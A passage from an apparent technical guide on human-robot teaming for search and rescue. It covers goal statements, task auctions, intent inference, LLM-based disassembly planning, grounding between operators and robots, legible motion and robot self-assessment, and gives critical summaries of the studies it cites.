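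A practical goal statement can cover the upper levels in four parts. The outcome is what the robot should bring about. The priorities determine what to sacrifice when it cannot achieve everything. The limits rule out certain actions whatever the gain, and the stopping conditions specify when it should break off and report. Klein and colleagues describe enforcing limits through policies, which are rules that people can change during operation and that separate software applies from outside the robot's program. A fault in that program then cannot exempt the robot from the rules.

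Suppose, as an invented example, that an explosion has damaged a plant and an operator sends a robot into the basement. The operator marks an area and gives the instruction "search the area". In a second version of the mission, an identical robot receives this:

- **Outcome:** find two missing workers, last seen in the pump room, or establish that they are not there.
- **Priorities:** reach the pump room before mapping anything else, and prefer a safe route to a fast one.
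- **Limits:** do not push debris or enter standing water.
- **Stopping conditions:** report on finding a person, on running out of routes to the pump room, or when the battery holds just enough charge for the return.

Fallen shelving blocks the corridor to the pump room. Some storerooms are one minute away, and a stairwell that may lead around the blockage is six minutes away. The robot's software gives each unexplored place a reward of 10 and takes off a tenth of what remains for every minute of travel. The storerooms are worth 10 × 0.9 = 9, and the stairwell is worth 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3.

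The robot with the bare instruction searches the storerooms. It follows the instruction correctly and covers a growing percentage of the area, but it gets no closer to the workers. The robot with the full statement tries the stairwell first because it may lead to the pump room. If the stairwell is also blocked, the robot reports that it has run out of routes. The operator can then ask somebody who knows the building for another way in, send a drone, or lift the ban on pushing debris.

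Somebody has to connect the pump room to the second robot's ranking of routes, either by writing software that does so or by setting the priority by hand. The robot does not have to understand why people search for missing workers, and adding "because two people are missing" to the instruction would change nothing if its planning software reads only coordinates. More detailed instructions also make more work for the operator, who has to keep every priority and limit up to date.

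### Changing goals without driving

Directed autonomy lets an operator change such rankings while the robots keep driving themselves. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes the version that Team CSIRO Data61 built for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge. The team combined Australia's national science agency with the drone company Emesent and the Georgia Institute of Technology. In an early round in 2019, its operators tended to set waypoints by hand, partly because they had had little time to train with the automatic exploration. Setting waypoints by hand required good communications, which they did not have. In the next round the robots explored by themselves but tended to bunch together, so the team had them divide the work by auction.

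The tasks in the auction include exploring a new area, dropping a radio relay and going back into range to exchange data. Each task has a reward, which shrinks with the time a robot would need to complete it. A robot keeps an ordered list of tasks, called a bundle, and bids for a new task according to how much it would add to the bundle's value:

bid = value of the bundle with the new task − value of the present bundle

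Suppose the discount is the same as in the basement example and an idle robot is six minutes from a spot where the operator wants a relay. It bids 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3. A second robot is on its way to a task three minutes away, and the relay spot is one minute beyond that. It bids 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, to add the relay to its bundle, so the busy robot wins. The operator does not need to compare the robots' positions or choose between them.

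Each robot broadcasts its bids, and all use the same rules to pick the winner, so any group of robots within radio range of one another can hold an auction without the operator's base station. If the operator calls one robot home, it releases its tasks and another can take them over. Because the robots carry the same kind of sensors and share their maps, one can continue an exploration that another began.

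The operator influences the auction mainly by placing tasks on the map for the robots to bid on, or by drawing three-dimensional regions that change the reward or priority of the tasks inside them. A higher priority works like an infinitely higher reward, so no saving in travel time can outweigh it, and the operator does not have to decide whether a stairwell should have a reward of 15 or 50. A region can also effectively close off an area the operator considers dangerous or unproductive, and it can apply to just one type of task or one robot.

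Drawing a region around unexplored ground is difficult because nobody knows how far that ground extends. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, which used the same team's system, describes a solution in which the operator can give priority to any path that crosses a region. In the basement, the operator could draw a small region across the foot of the stairwell to prioritize everything the robots discovered beyond it.

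In 2021, the team admitted that regions were powerful but could be difficult to use, and was looking for simpler ways to do common things such as assigning a task to a particular robot. The later paper lists direct assignment among the operator's options. It also describes two matching runs in which an added obstacle left only a narrow gap. The robots without an operator got stuck on the near side, while the operator in the other run intervened and got past the obstacle. This supports letting a person redirect the search, although it is a single incident from the missions that tested the system.

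Auctions also leave a gap in common ground, because a priority region records where the operator wants the robots to go but not why. If the robots find the missing workers elsewhere, the region keeps its priority until the operator removes it. The operators in the 2022 missions were experts with about 100 runs each, but they did not always find the robots' behaviour understandable, even when the robots had done well. An operator who cannot tell why a robot chose a task will find it hard to judge which priority to change.

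### Estimating the goal from the joystick

Drawing regions takes time, and an operator watching live video may see something that needs attention now. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025), the robot estimates a new goal from how the operator steers. The robot has a map and a final destination, such as a supply station, and sets off by itself. The operator may spot intermediate goals that are not in the robot's software, such as a victim.

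When the operator steers, the software estimates a cone-shaped area that probably contains the next stretch of the intended route. It plans a path inside the cone, then extends it to the final destination. If the new path suits the operator, the robot can continue by itself. The operator can also affect the robot's immediate movement through a controller that combines the operator's commands with the software's. Zhang and colleagues trained the software entirely in simulation, using computer-generated paths instead of human steering.

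Ten people then tried the system on a real robot. They spent 60.4% less time interacting with the robot than under direct control, and 10.1% less than under a simpler form of shared control based on fixed rules. The robot kept 13.2% more clearance from obstacles than under direct control, and the average completion time was the shortest of the three methods. Participants also rated the system easier to use and less demanding.

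The two percentages for interaction time imply that most of the benefit came from the fixed rules rather than the learned prediction. If direct control took 100 minutes of interaction, the simpler method would take about 44 and the new method 39.6. The fixed rules would save about 56 minutes, and the prediction about four more. None of these figures measures how often the estimate was wrong.

The estimate could easily be wrong. If the operator steered left to avoid a puddle, for example, the cone might point into a side room. The robot would then replan its path through that room, and the operator would have to steer against it. In this design the error should usually cause only a detour, because the estimate covers a short stretch, the path still leads to the final destination and the operator can keep correcting the robot. A robot that inferred a whole mission from the same movement could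 go wrong for much longer before anyone noticed.

Steering also reveals little about an operator's higher-level intentions. Prem Maben and colleagues describe a simulated rescue in which an operator drives a ground vehicle towards a survivor, sees debris and backs away. The operator decides against using the available drone, to save time, then examines the debris on camera and steers round it. Software that observed only the retreat might reasonably infer that the operator needed the drone's help, which the operator had just rejected. Maben and colleagues say the use of intent inference for search-and-rescue teams is still limited. Their platform records what operators do so that software can later estimate how likely different intentions are, but that estimation is still in development.

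### Changing the plan in words

Robots have less to infer when an operator can type or say what has changed. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2025), an operator directs two robot arms this way as they take apart an electric-vehicle battery. The task resembles dismantling a contaminated plant in that the parts vary and have to come off in a workable order.

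Software first turns the camera images into a written list of parts and their positions. A large language model uses this list and the operator's instruction, such as to remove only the battery cells, to propose an order of removal. The system runs the model several times to get different proposals. The model then checks their format and order, and a conventional program rejects any that include an object missing from the scene. The operator can inspect and edit the order before the arms move, change the goal while the arms are working, or take control.

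Even a simple instruction needs interpretation. The arms cannot remove "only" a cell if screws hold it down. The planner's standing instructions therefore require it to include the removal of any blocking parts in its plan, and to return a fixed error message when it cannot produce a valid plan.

Erdogan and colleagues tested the planner on 200 real scenes with 600 instructions, checking whether it got the whole sequence right and whether it got the next step right. They also measured the time to execution with human participants, who rated their perceived workload on a standard questionnaire. They conclude that the system reliably turned instructions into safe plans with little effort from the user. However, the test scenes showed battery parts on a workbench, where the cameras had a much better view than they would in a smoky basement.

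The checks can also catch a part that does not exist or a cell scheduled before its screws, but they can miss a misunderstood instruction. An operator who types "remove the left one" may mean a different left from the one in the planner's coordinates, and the resulting plan could be complete and physically possible but target the wrong part. Only the operator's review can catch that error, and only if the display makes clear which part the plan refers to.

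When operators change a goal during execution, they also need to decide what happens to unfinished work. If an operator cancels the removal of a cell that an arm is already holding, the new instruction should specify whether the arm puts the cell back, sets it down or finishes the step.

### When the robot should ask

Some goals require a conversation. In a 2004 example from Klein and colleagues, a navigation service can find the fastest or shortest route, but a traveller may want the least confusing one, which depends on the landmarks that this traveller would recognise. A current language model could handle this request far better than the services of that time, but it would still need to find out what the traveller knows, and the easiest way is to ask.

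Asking takes the operator's attention, so a robot should not ask about everything. A rough rule is to ask when

*p* × *L* > *q*

where *p* is the probability that the robot's estimate is wrong, *L* is the loss if it acts on a wrong estimate, and *q* is the cost of the question. Suppose a robot has a 20% chance of misreading a turn of the joystick, and the mistake would waste ten seconds. The expected loss is two seconds, less than the operator would need to read and answer a question, so the robot should act on its estimate and let the operator correct it. For a valve that could set off an explosion, even a 1% chance of having the wrong one justifies a question that takes a minute.

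The weak point in this rule is *p*, because the software that misread the operator also estimates how likely it is to be wrong. The team should therefore make confirmation of irreversible actions one of the limits in the goal statement, so that the robot has to ask however confident its software is. The team also has to decide in advance what the robot does if no answer comes. Fong's robot could safely decide for itself about an obstacle, but a robot with its gripper on a valve should wait.

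For cases in between, the robot can act on its estimate and announce it. A message such as "Going to the pump room by the east stairs" takes a second or two to read and needs no reply if it is right. If it is wrong, the operator can correct it before the robot drives six minutes to the stairs. The announcement also meets the compact's requirement that each party tell the other how it has understood a signal.

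## Keeping a shared picture of the task

A short message such as "Going to the pump room by the east stairs" works only if "the east stairs" refers to the same staircase for the operator and the robot's software. The software takes "east" from its own map, while the operator may be looking at a floor plan pinned to a wall. If the two don't agree, the operator may approve a route that the robot is not going to take.

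The operator also needs situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening around the robot, what it means and what will happen next. One person can have situation awareness alone, but common ground requires at least two parties. An operator who spots a cracked ceiling on the video immediately has better situation awareness, but the crack becomes common ground only when the robot's software has a record of it and the operator can tell that it does.

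### What operator and robot need to share

According to Klein and colleagues, some of the most important things for human teams to share are each member's role, skills and goals, and the routines the team can carry out. They add each member's "stance", which includes fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities. A team with a remote robot also has to share a map, because its members are in different places. The table gives invented examples of how operator and robot can differ on each point.

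| What they need to share | What the operator assumes | What the robot's software has recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The map and the robot's place in it | The robot is at the door on the video | The robot is one door further back |
| Task status | The room is finished, because the robot has been inside | The room is 60% covered and still open |
| Responsibility | The robot will stop itself before the stairs | The operator is steering, so automatic stopping is off |
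| Abilities | The arm can lift what it lifted this morning | A hot motor has halved the arm's limit |
| What each knows the other knows | The robot has registered the blocked door on the video | The operator has read the battery warning, because it was on the screen |

The last row is the hardest to get right. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) proposes that a software agent keep three records: "Me" for what it has concluded, "They" for what its teammate probably knows, and "We" for what it can treat as common ground. Suppose a robot's laser scanner finds a blocked door while the operator is looking at another robot's video. The agent records the door in "Me" but not in "They", and this difference can prompt it to message the operator. The proposal is a hypothesis about what would help.

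Wray and colleagues also follow Clark in dividing common ground by its origin, and show how each part can fail when a person and a software agent watch an airspace together. Some common ground exists before the work starts. It fails if, for example, the operator sets a rule for "fast-moving threats" and the agent has no definition of "fast". Some comes from what has happened so far, and fails when the two think they have agreed on a reference point but each has a different object in mind. The rest comes from the current scene, and can fail because "the threats on the left" may mean the left of the screen or the left of an aircraft.

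They consider weak initial common ground and differences in perception the most pressing problems. This ranking is informed opinion based on their experience of building military systems, talks with other experts and procurement documents, not a count of errors. Differences in perception probably cause at least as much trouble for ground robots. For example, a glass door may be obvious on video, but a laser scanner may measure straight through it, so the map shows an opening.

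### Grounding a message

Grounding is the set of exchanges by which the parties establish, check and repair common ground. Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. If the evidence shows a problem, they repair it before moving on. They stop when both believe the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes, a standard Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion.

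Suppose an operator types "Inspect the valve by the stairs". Clark and Brennan distinguish four states that a listener may be in, which translate to a robot as follows:

- **State 0:** the robot has not registered any message.
- **State 1:** it has registered a message but not decoded it correctly.
- **State 2:** it has the exact words.
- **State 3:** it has picked out the valve that the operator meant.

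An automatic reply of "command received" rules out state 0 and perhaps state 1, but the operator still can't tell whether the robot is in state 2 or state 3. A robot in state 2 may go to the wrong valve.

People usually want positive evidence that the other person has understood, not just an absence of complaints. Clark and Brennan describe three common forms, all of which are weaker when they come from a robot. One is an acknowledgement, such as "uh huh". A person who says this has usually been following, but software can send an acknowledgement before it has interpreted anything. Another is a fitting next step, such as an answer to a question, but a robot's next step can be ambiguous. If it sets off towards the stairs, it may be going to the right valve, going to the wrong one, or still carrying out its previous task. The most basic form is continued attention, which people show by where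 they look, but a camera pointed at a valve does not prove that any software is analysing the picture.

Klein and colleagues use Clark's ladder, in which the receiver of a message has to attend to it, perceive its content, understand it and act on it. Between people, reaching a higher rung is usually evidence of having reached the lower ones, since somebody who answers a question sensibly must have heard it. This inference is less safe with a robot, which may do the right thing for an unrelated reason. If an auction between robots has already sent one to the stairwell, the operator can't tell from its arrival there whether it received the latest command.

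The best evidence of understanding depends on what the parties have to get right. People who need exact words repeat them. In a study of British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers read the number back more than 70% of the time. People who need to identify an object tend to point at it, describe it in another way or agree on which one they mean before saying more about it. In one recorded exchange, an expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump names a part and waits for "okay" before explaining where it goes.

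An operator can do the same by selecting a valve and waiting for the robot to outline it on the video before giving the order to turn it. If the robot only repeats "valve 12", it has received the right number, but the software may still link that number to a different valve from the one the operator means.

People also share the work of grounding. According to Clark and Brennan, they try to minimise their combined effort, so a speaker often gives a rough description and lets the listener ask questions. A robot that cannot ask questions leaves this work to the operator, who has to word the command exactly and then check the result. Nobody can do this for every instruction during a long mission, so the team should set a high grounding criterion for the valve and a low one for "look left", where a mistake wastes a second and is immediately visible.

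### The briefing before entry

A briefing gives the parties their initial common ground. The people need to agree on names for places, who may give the robot orders and how they will tell each other about changes to the plan. They then have to enter the same names in the robot's map and set its starting position and limits. An operator can test the result by having the robot outline the door that its map labels as room 11. People should also know what the robot will miss, such as writing on doors if its software cannot read.

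A briefing can also give the robot a routine that worked for an earlier team. *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory* (Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx, 2026) tested this in an online simulation where a player and a virtual robot had to free a victim from a pile of rocks. Only the robot could move large rocks, but the player was better at predicting which rocks would fall.

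Earlier players had recorded 209 patterns of collaboration, each consisting of a situation and a sequence of actions. Kim and colleagues grouped these with a machine-learning method and selected the most typical pattern from the group with the highest success rate. In this pattern, the robot picks up large rocks from the top of the pile and drops them to the right. The researchers stored this one pattern in the robot's memory and had 20 students play eight rounds each.

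The students rescued the victim in 41.3% of rounds, compared with 25.7% for an earlier group whose robot had started with an empty memory. Their average time was about 11% shorter. The biggest difference was in the first round, when 55% succeeded, compared with none in the earlier group. But the victim suffered more harm on average, probably from falling rocks, and the stored pattern seemed to hurt performance at the end. The success rate was 5% in round 7, compared with 23.8% for the earlier group, and 10% in round 8, compared with 25%. The later rounds included a brown rock that could make the rescue impossible if the team handled it badly, and the pattern did not cover it.

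The experiment used an earlier group for comparison, and its 160 rounds are not independent because each student played eight. The stored pattern also has no step for the human player. The experiment therefore shows that a useful routine can give a robot a better start, but it provides little evidence about whether the robot and player shared more knowledge. The late rounds suggest that a stored routine used in a real briefing needs a note of the conditions it came from, so that somebody can switch it off when those conditions change.

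### Updates during the mission

Common ground goes out of date as soon as the robot starts moving. Klein and colleagues distinguish between sustaining it, through reminders and clarifications, and updating team members who were busy or could not see a change. Robot operators often need updates because they also talk to commanders, read plans or watch other robots.

*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a short summary of the robot's surroundings helps an operator in this position. The software turned sensor readings into three scores between 0 and 1, for signs of human activity, radiation and laser scanner interference. A warning sounded whenever a score rose.

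Each participant completed two five-minute search missions, one with the scores and one without. The robot followed a set route unless the participant took over, and one of the two victims was hidden away from that route. During the missions, participants also had to judge whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images, which repeatedly distracted them. Ruan and colleagues recruited 16 people and analysed the results of 14. They identify the robot as a Jackal, a small wheeled vehicle, and list its sensors, but they also call the arena simulated, so it is unclear whether participants drove a physical robot.

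With the scores, participants changed control mode sooner when the situation changed (p = 0.040), reported a lower workload (p = 0.007) and trusted their own situation awareness more (p = 0.031). They did not find significantly more victims (p = 0.102) or get the robot back in time significantly more often.

These results are encouraging but weak. Ruan and colleagues compared twelve measures without correcting for the number of comparisons because they considered the study exploratory. The simplest correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, and none of the results meets that threshold. Some of the gain in speed may also have come from the warning sound instead of the scores, although a few participants lost time by waiting three seconds for the sound to finish. Participants' trust in their situation awareness also doesn't show whether it was accurate. A better test would stop the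 mission and ask them where the robot was and what was around it.

The robot needs updates too, especially about events its sensors cannot detect. If a missing worker leaves by another exit and somebody tells the operator by radio, the robot will keep searching until the operator changes its task. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe the same problem in office work. They studied two research teams and their own use of a shared store of files that both people and AI agents consulted. People's intentions often changed without the written goals being updated, and the agents kept working from the old text.

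They describe a cycle in which team members build a shared understanding, act on it, begin to see the situation differently and have to rebuild that understanding. None of their cases involved robots, and they have not yet tested the framework. Still, the priority regions that operators draw for search robots can go out of date in the same way. An operator could label each region with the reason for it, such as "until we find both workers", and review every region whenever news arrives from outside.

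### How a shared picture breaks down

A breakdown of common ground begins when each party acts on something it wrongly treats as shared. It can last a long time because both parties' actions seem reasonable. In an invented example, a robot has to search rooms 11 and 12, which are next to each other on a corridor, followed by room 13.

1. The robot's wheels slip on rubble. Its software now places it one door short of its true position.
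2. The robot enters room 12, which its software records as room 11. The operator sees "12" painted on the door and assumes that the software has registered the same room.
3. The robot finds nobody and sends the message "Room searched. Continuing to the other room." The operator clicks OK, thinking that room 12 is done and room 11 comes next. The software treats the click as confirmation that room 11 is done and room 12 comes next.
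4. The robot drives into room 13, which its software records as room 12. The operator, who has been answering a radio call, glances at the map and sees the robot in room 12. It must be taking a second look, the operator thinks, before it goes to room 11.
5. The robot reports that it has searched both rooms. The operator tells the rescue team that both are empty, but nobody has looked in room 11.

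The slip caused the position error, but the exchange in step 3 turned it into a false report. The message did not name the room, so the operator could accept it without noticing the disagreement. "Room 11 searched" would have conflicted with the number on the door. In step 4 the operator had another chance to notice the error, but explained the odd position away. Bob and Alice did much the same in the convoy, when each invented a reason for the other's strange driving.

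Several signs can warn an operator that this has begun:

- The video and the map disagree, even slightly.
- The robot does something that makes sense only if the operator supplies a reason for it.
- A task takes much more or less time than expected.
- A reply does not quite fit the question.
- The operator keeps having to make the same correction.
- Messages and clicks go back and forth without naming any place or object.

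A task can be going wrong even when no one is asking questions. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a study in which 40 people solved puzzles by text chat with GPT-4.1, a language model. The study did not involve a robot. One partner could see a target pattern of four pieces and guided the other, who chose from 24 similar pieces. The person gave the instructions in half of the pairs, and the AI gave them in the other half. Half of the pairs had a shared view, in which the partner giving instructions also received pictures of the work so far.

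Human-AI pairs with a shared view were more likely to reproduce the pattern exactly than those without one (p < 0.001). In similar experiments with two people, pairs without a shared view compensated by describing and asking more. Human-AI pairs without a shared view used about as many words as those with one, and made fewer clarifications and repairs. When one participant asked "is that right?", the AI replied that it could not see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition.

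Poelitz and colleagues limit their conclusions to GPT-4.1, and newer models may do better. The study also had only ten people for each combination of role and view. But the result gives operators a reason to be careful on missions with poor video, when they may assume an exchange is going smoothly because it is quiet.

The causes of misunderstanding also seem to change with the robot's autonomy. *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) reports a two-year observational study of people who worked with a robot that searched for signs of life in Chile's Atacama Desert, directed by scientists in Pittsburgh. The study examined how people reached an accurate understanding of the robot's context, plans and actions, and what got in the way.

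When the robot had little autonomy, the users mainly struggled with missing context, such as what was around the robot and what had happened to it. When it made more decisions itself, they had more trouble working out why it had done something. An operator driving a robot by hand should therefore first question their understanding of its surroundings, while an operator of a self-directed robot should also ask what led to its latest decision.

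This is an old study of one system, and things besides the system's autonomy may have changed over the two years. But its findings are consistent with those from the 2012 block-collecting game and the 2022 underground missions, where people had trouble following highly autonomous partners.

### Checks after a surprise

When something unexpected happens, the team should establish what each person believes and what the robot reports before anyone tries to explain the event. Someone asked "Is the robot in room 12?" may say yes without checking. It is better to have the robot report its room and the operator read the number on the door, then compare the two.

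People should compare their answers with each other too. In one of the teams Lindley and colleagues studied, an AI agent asked structured questions one at a time before it began an analysis. One question drew three different answers from three team members, who had not realised they disagreed. A control team could do the same in half a minute by having each person write down where the robot is and what it will do next.

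A good first check is the robot's position, because a wrong position can corrupt everything recorded since. In the corridor example, the software's list of searched rooms was wrong only because its position was wrong, and the list would have looked complete to an operator who checked nothing else. The operator can then check which tasks the robot has recorded as finished, and after that who is controlling what. If the robot is moving towards something it could damage, the operator should stop it before checking anything.

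### Repairing a misunderstanding

Clark and Brennan note that people prefer to correct their own mistakes, partly because this takes less joint effort than having someone else point them out. A robot that has lost track of its position often cannot detect the error, so the operator has to find it and the robot has to accept the correction. The interface must therefore let the operator correct the robot's records as well as steer it. Steering the robot back to room 11 would achieve little if its software still recorded that room as room 10.

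The team also has to correct everything that depended on the mistake. Moving the robot's marker to the correct door fixes its position from then on, but room 11 is still on the list of searched rooms. The operator has to find the last point at which the video and the map agreed, check the records made since then, and put room 11 back on the list of rooms to search. The rescue team has heard that the room is empty, so somebody must also tell them that it may not be. A written log makes this much easier than relying on memory, since everyone can reread what the robot reported and when.

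Finally, the operator should check that the correction lasts. In one of Poelitz and colleagues' puzzles, a participant told the AI to rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees after placing it. In the next puzzle, the AI placed the same piece the wrong way round again, and the participant had to repeat the correction. A robot can likewise repeat an error if an operator corrects its position on the screen but the software keeps comparing its laser readings with the same faulty map. At the next door, the operator can check that the room number matches the map before the robot goes in.

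## Signalling state, intention and limits

An operator can compare a door number with the map only if the display shows where the software places the robot on that map. Designers have to decide in advance which details like this the robot will show without being asked. People near the robot need signals too. A firefighter at a tunnel entrance or a technician changing the battery may have no screen, and an unexpected movement of the arm could injure them.

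### Four kinds of signal

A robot can signal what it is doing, what it will do next, what it can perceive and how likely it is to fail. The table gives examples of each for people in different places.

| Content | For a remote operator | For a person near the robot |
|---|---|---|
| What it is doing | Status text that names the task and the place | A coloured light or a spoken phrase |
| What it will do next | The planned path on the map, or a preview of the arm's movement | The shape of its movement, an arrow projected on the floor, or a spoken announcement |
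| What it can perceive | Shading over the ground its sensors have covered, and outlines around detected objects | The direction its cameras face, or augmented-reality markers at the edges of its view |
| How likely it is to fail | A rating before the task, or a warning colour on part of the path | A spoken warning, or a light reserved for trouble |

Status text can give the operator exact names, and it stays on the screen if the operator was looking away. A sound can alert an operator who is watching another robot, but it ends quickly and rarely indicates where the problem is. A map overlay shows the location, but it is only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position.

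Several people near the robot can see a light at once, but it can show only a few states, and everyone has to learn what the colours mean. Speech can give a reason if people can hear it. Augmented reality draws computer graphics over the wearer's view of the real scene, so it can mark an exact spot. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier uses. In one, warehouse workers felt safer when the system showed them robots hidden behind racks. In another, people did their task faster and more accurately when a headset showed a robot arm's planned movement than when a flat display did.

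### Legible motion

A robot's movement is a signal to anyone watching. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguished two properties of movement that people tend to confuse. They call movement predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out early and with confidence. They compare legible movement to handwriting, which people make neater when somebody else has to read it.

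Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement. A goal then seems likely if the robot has made good progress towards it. If path length is the measure of efficiency, as in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), the model simplifies to

P(*G* | path from *S* to *Q*) ∝ P(*G*) × exp[*d*(*S*, *G*) − *d*(*Q*, *G*)]

Here *S* is the start, *Q* is the robot's current position, *G* is a possible goal and *d* is the shortest distance between two points. P(*G*) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved, and the term in brackets is how much closer the robot has come to that goal. The full formula also includes the length of the path so far, which cancels out because it is the same for every goal.

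Suppose two doors are 2 m apart and equally likely, and a robot starts 8 m directly in front of the right door, which is its goal. If it drives straight, at the halfway point it is 4 m closer to the right door and 3.77 m closer to the left one. The probability that an observer assigns to the right door is

*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*³·⁷⁷) ≈ 56%

This is barely better than a guess. If the robot instead swings out to 3 m right of the straight line at that point, it is 3 m closer to the right door but only 1.84 m closer to the left one. The probability rises to 76%, and the path grows from 8 m to 10 m.

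These percentages depend on the unit of distance. If distance were measured in feet, the same two paths would give about 68% and 98%. The ranking of the paths would stay the same, but a designer would have to fit the scale to real observers before relying on the percentages.

To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal *G*\* over the journey, and give early moments more weight:

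legibility = ∫ P(*G*\* | path up to *t*) (*T* − *t*) d*t* / ∫ (*T* − *t*) d*t*

*T* is the duration of the journey. A robot that reveals its goal only at the last moment therefore scores badly.

Exaggerating the path further soon stops being worthwhile. If the robot in the example swung out 6 m, its path would be 14.4 m long and the probability would reach only 82%. With three doors in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, since a swerve would suggest the door on that side. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulated examples, the legible path also passed much closer to an obstacle than the direct path did. Among debris, the added risk of collision could outweigh the gain in legibility. Exaggeration also helps only if the observer can see it. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes methods that account for the observer's viewpoint and what is hidden from it. An operator looking through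 the robot's own camera would probably learn more from a planned path shown on the map, which doesn't lengthen the route.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes newer methods that learn legible movement from data. It criticises one of them for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings are. For example, a robot facing a single door does not need to swerve to show where it is going.

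### Does legible motion help?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people for an online experiment. Some of them watched a video of a dot, a two-armed robot or a person moving towards one of two neighbouring objects, and stopped the video as soon as they knew which object it was. Their scores, which were higher for earlier correct answers, averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the direct ones. Random answers would have averaged 2.5. The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019).

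One reason may be that people disagree about what efficient movement looks like. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the two-armed robot to reach, each described a different path. One thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and another thought it would push against the neighbouring object.

A second experiment, with 297 usable responses, compared seven increasingly exaggerated paths. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path before they guessed. They were less confident with extreme exaggeration than with moderate exaggeration, and more likely to think the robot was heading for neither object.

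Working with a robot is harder than watching a video of one. In a 2015 experiment summarised in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), people had to predict which goal a robot arm would reach for and act accordingly. Legible movement made the interaction more fluent and gave people a greater sense of collaboration. Dragan's doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), also reports better task performance in a physical collaboration. Many of the other reported benefits are in how people perceive the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), for example, lists earlier findings that legible motion can improve perceived safety, comfort and trust.

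The most relevant results for operators come from shared control. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used legible movement to show operators which object the software estimates they want. At each moment, the software favours movements that would be likely if the operator wanted that object and unlikely if the operator wanted the other one. The robot takes over completely when the operator lets go of the joystick, so an operator who sees that the estimate is right can stop steering.

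In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in almost the same direction. When the program paused halfway, they had to say which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they answered correctly in 54% of trials, close to chance. They were right in 96% of trials with moderately legible movement and 99% with strongly legible movement. Some preferred the moderate version because the strong one felt too assertive.

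Another 15 people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible movement reduced the average force of their joystick commands by 27%, and they rated the robot as much more intuitive, but each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. With two neighbouring valves, seeing early which one the arm is approaching would be worth an extra second.

### Showing what the robot can see

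People tend to assume that a robot sees what they would see in its place. A person's field of view is over 180 degrees wide, but Pepper, the humanoid robot in Wang and colleagues' experiment, has a field of view of 54.4 degrees. The researchers had 41 people assemble a model aeroplane from parts on a table in front of the robot. For each part, the participant had to judge whether Pepper could see it, then either ask the robot for it or offer to fetch it.

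Participants wore a headset that could add one of four cues to the scene. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

| Cue | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% |
| Blocks on the table at the edges of the view | 95% |

The cue on the table worked best, probably because people did not have to work out where the robot's line of sight would fall. But people took longer to interpret it than the panels, averaging 11.4 seconds rather than 6.6. Participants' confidence and workload hardly differed between the cues, so a survey of opinions would not have shown the benefit.

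These results are promising but less certain than they appear from the percentages. Only about 20 people used each of the last two cues, and they had already tried the others, so practice may have helped. The statistical tests compared each cue with chance, not with the 66% people achieved without a cue. The four people who misjudged with the panels were also very confident, averaging 6.5 out of 7. Some had mistaken the panels for beams of light and thought the robot could see whatever was inside them, but the panels marked what it could not see.

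A remote operator faces a similar problem when the robot reports that it has searched a room. Shading on the map could show which parts its cameras covered, so an unshaded corner would stand out before anyone declares the room empty. The experiment did not test this, but its results suggest marking the boundary of the cameras' coverage on the room's floor instead of adding a viewing angle to the robot's icon.

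### Reporting expected proficiency

Before a task, a robot can also estimate and report how well it is likely to do. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested these reports online with 155 people. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid with debris, which could knock it off course, and craters, which ended the task. Participants could drive the robot, let it drive itself or abort the mission.

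Before each task, the software simulated the journey 100 times. Each run lost 1 point for every step and 100 for a crater, and gained 100 for reaching the goal. The software compared the scores above zero with those below zero and converted the comparison into one of five ratings, from "very bad" to "very good". The participant then read a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

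Teams with these reports lost the robot in a crater significantly less often than teams with no reports (p < 0.0001), but participants did not trust the robot significantly more. This makes sense, because an accurate report should lower trust in a robot that is about to fail.

However, participants also aborted more missions, so some of the avoided failures were unfinished missions. The payment rules encouraged this by deducting 5 points for a failure and 3 for an abort. In a real building, aborting a mission may save the robot but leave a victim unfound. The test also treated the 904 missions as independent, although each participant did several, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

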